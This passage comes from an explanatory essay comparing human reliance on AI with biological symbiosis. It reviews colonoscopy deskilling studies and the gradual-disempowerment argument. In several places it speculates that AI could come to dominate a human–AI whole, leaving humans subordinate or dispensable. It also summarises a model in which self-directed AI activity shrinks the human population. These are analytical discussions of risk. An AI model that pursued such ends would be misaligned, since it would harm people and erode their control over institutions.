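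The mixtures lasted because the researchers kept applying their rule. Rainey cites mathematical models in which the partners evolve interactions that hold a mixture together after the rule ends, but the bacteria in this experiment hadn't yet evolved them.

It is also doubtful that the change would be as fast as he expects, if he means natural selection on families. If one kind of human–AI pair left 10% more descendants than another in every generation, it would take about 96 generations, or 2,400 years at 25 years per generation, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 23,000 years. The same AI lineages would have to stay with the same families throughout, but AI companies now replace their models within a few years at most.

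Rainey might answer that AI can change people's behaviour without selection. He compares AI with a hammer, which also extends what people can do and whose design changes in response to its users. But a hammer can barely respond to the person holding it, whereas AI can learn from its user and influence that person's behaviour immediately. People could therefore come to rely on AI within a lifetime, but they would do so through learning, which would happen whether or not anyone inherited a device.

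### The mitochondrion's position

Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition won't necessarily control the result. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the bacterial partner. If selection acted on human–AI combinations, it would favour whatever arrangement made them reproduce best. AI might coordinate the whole more effectively than people could. Humans, despite having created AI, could then have "an essential but subordinate role", as mitochondria do.

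Hochberg, quoted in the institute's 2025 release, says such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening. Many earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a part can still do badly within a stable whole, and Lynch and colleagues' model suggests that exploitation can persist between partners that can't separate.

The comparison with mitochondria may even be too favourable to humans, because the cell still needs its mitochondria. If AI systems stop needing people while people still need AI, humans would be more like *Nardonella*, the symbiont that weevils replaced.

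*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models part of this danger. In the model, AI activity that serves people helps the human population grow, self-directed AI activity harms it, and AI's influence rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. The human population can decline even while AI still does some useful things for people. That decline then weakens AI reproduction and makes AI more vulnerable to shocks, which reduces the harm. This limit on the harm lasts only as long as AI needs humans to reproduce, and the paper argues that AI lineages could become less dependent on humans.

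Other people might also be the ones in control. In 2023, Rainey's main worry about inherited devices was that a state, or a political or religious group, could interfere with what parents passed on and bias their children's behaviour. In that case some humans would be using AI to subordinate others, and calling AI the dominant partner would hide who was responsible.

### Do people lose skills while AI is present?

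All this assumes that people become less able to manage without AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors who regularly used such a system did when it was off.

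Researchers used past records from four Polish centres and 19 doctors to compare 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived with 648 that the doctors later performed without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived.

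The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean that better doctors had more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that had an unusually good period would tend to return to its average afterwards.

Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors might have missed more adenomas even if AI had no effect on their skill. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical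 diagnosis. Of the nine studies Sánchez appraised in detail, this was the only one about keeping a skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (a polyp is a growth that may be an adenoma).

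| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose by 7.6 percentage points when they got AI and fell by only 3.2 when they gave it up. If AI had become entrenched, they should have lost more than they gained. Some of the gain they kept may have come from practice or from a change in their patients, who were older and more often had symptoms in the last phase. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the first phase and the last.

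The trial doesn't rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate after AI runs from about 23% to 31%. A rate at the lower end would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, though the two studies measured different things. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse after AI and three did better. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their individual results are weak evidence.

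Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps AI makes doctors less attentive, but they recover once they stop using it. This is plausible, but neither study followed the same doctors through a loss and a recovery. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

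The evidence therefore suggests that one visual skill may decline, perhaps temporarily. It does not cover doctors who learn with AI from the beginning, since everyone in the Norwegian trial had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. Doctors who learn with AI might never acquire the unaided skill, in which case they would have nothing to recover when the AI was off.

### When institutions stop needing people

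Humans could become dependent on AI even if no individual's skills measurably declined. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought to function. As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people. For example, a state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less incentive to represent its citizens than one that taxed their wages.

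In this argument, people also lose the influence they have through formal channels such as voting and consumer choice. The losses can reinforce one another, because economic power affects politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible, even if AI improves gradually and no AI system seizes power.

Their argument is mainly about influence, whereas the colonoscopy studies are about ability. Influence and ability are connected because an organisation that stops employing people for a task also stops training people to do it. Each worker may stay just as skilled until retirement, but eventually the organisation has nobody who can do the work. Measuring current workers' skills wouldn't detect this loss.

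Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure institutions that have already lost control. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems spread, because they decide which ones to deploy and fund, but adds that this influence may not produce the behaviour they want.

### How far the comparison with symbionts holds

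Human dependence on AI differs from the biological cases in that people lose no genes, and nothing like Muller's ratchet is destroying their capacity to learn. If a doctor stops noticing adenomas because she relies on AI, her children can still learn to find them as easily as she did.

This is a strong objection to the idea that individuals are becoming like *Buchnera*. It is weaker for institutions, because the knowledge they hold, such as how to run a power grid or make a vaccine, was never in anyone's genes. People with intact genes could relearn it, provided that teachers, records or working examples survive.

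Humans don't need AI to reproduce. A female *Asobara tabida* can't make eggs without *Wolbachia*, but people had children throughout history without AI and still can. The human species could almost certainly survive the loss of AI, but most of its members could still come to need it, as they already need farming. People can have children without farms, but there would be far too little food for today's population. AI could become necessary in the same way if food supply, medicine and electricity relied on it and nobody knew how to run them any other way.

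Human–AI pairs also don't reproduce as units. Rainey's argument allows for this, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that his paper sets out how to recognise a transition rather than predicting one. The lack of joint reproduction counts against the claim that humans and AI are already one individual, even if institutions forget how to work without AI. But it doesn't show that people are free to leave, since the tubeworm *Riftia* can't leave its bacteria even though it doesn't inherit them.

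Institutional forgetting most weakens the objection that people can relearn lost skills. While some skilled people remain, a skill can recover in steps, because each newly trained person can use it at once and teach others. If each skilled person trains two more every five years, their number triples in that time. A profession in which 10% of members still had a skill could restore it to everyone in about 10 years. Starting from 1%, it would take about 21 years. If nobody had the skill, people would have to work it out from records and experiments. Lee guesses, for example, that rebuilding the chip industry without its workers might take decades.

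AI could teach people the skills they had forgotten before they stopped relying on it. A planned withdrawal from AI would therefore be much easier than a sudden loss, after which people would have to relearn those skills without its help.

Organisations may still let such skills disappear, for the same reason that *Prochlorococcus* lost its protective enzyme. Suppose a company spends 2% of its revenue on keeping staff who can work without AI, but would lose only 1% to AI failures without them. It gains by giving up the skill, and so do its competitors. Each company may assume that it could hire skilled people from elsewhere during a long failure, but that wouldn't work if every company had made the same choice.

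Governments could require hospitals and power companies to work without AI at regular intervals. This would help preserve the ability to manage alone, as the occasional birth of a host without its symbiont does. Nobody knows how much practice people would need. The Polish doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If AI did cause the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.
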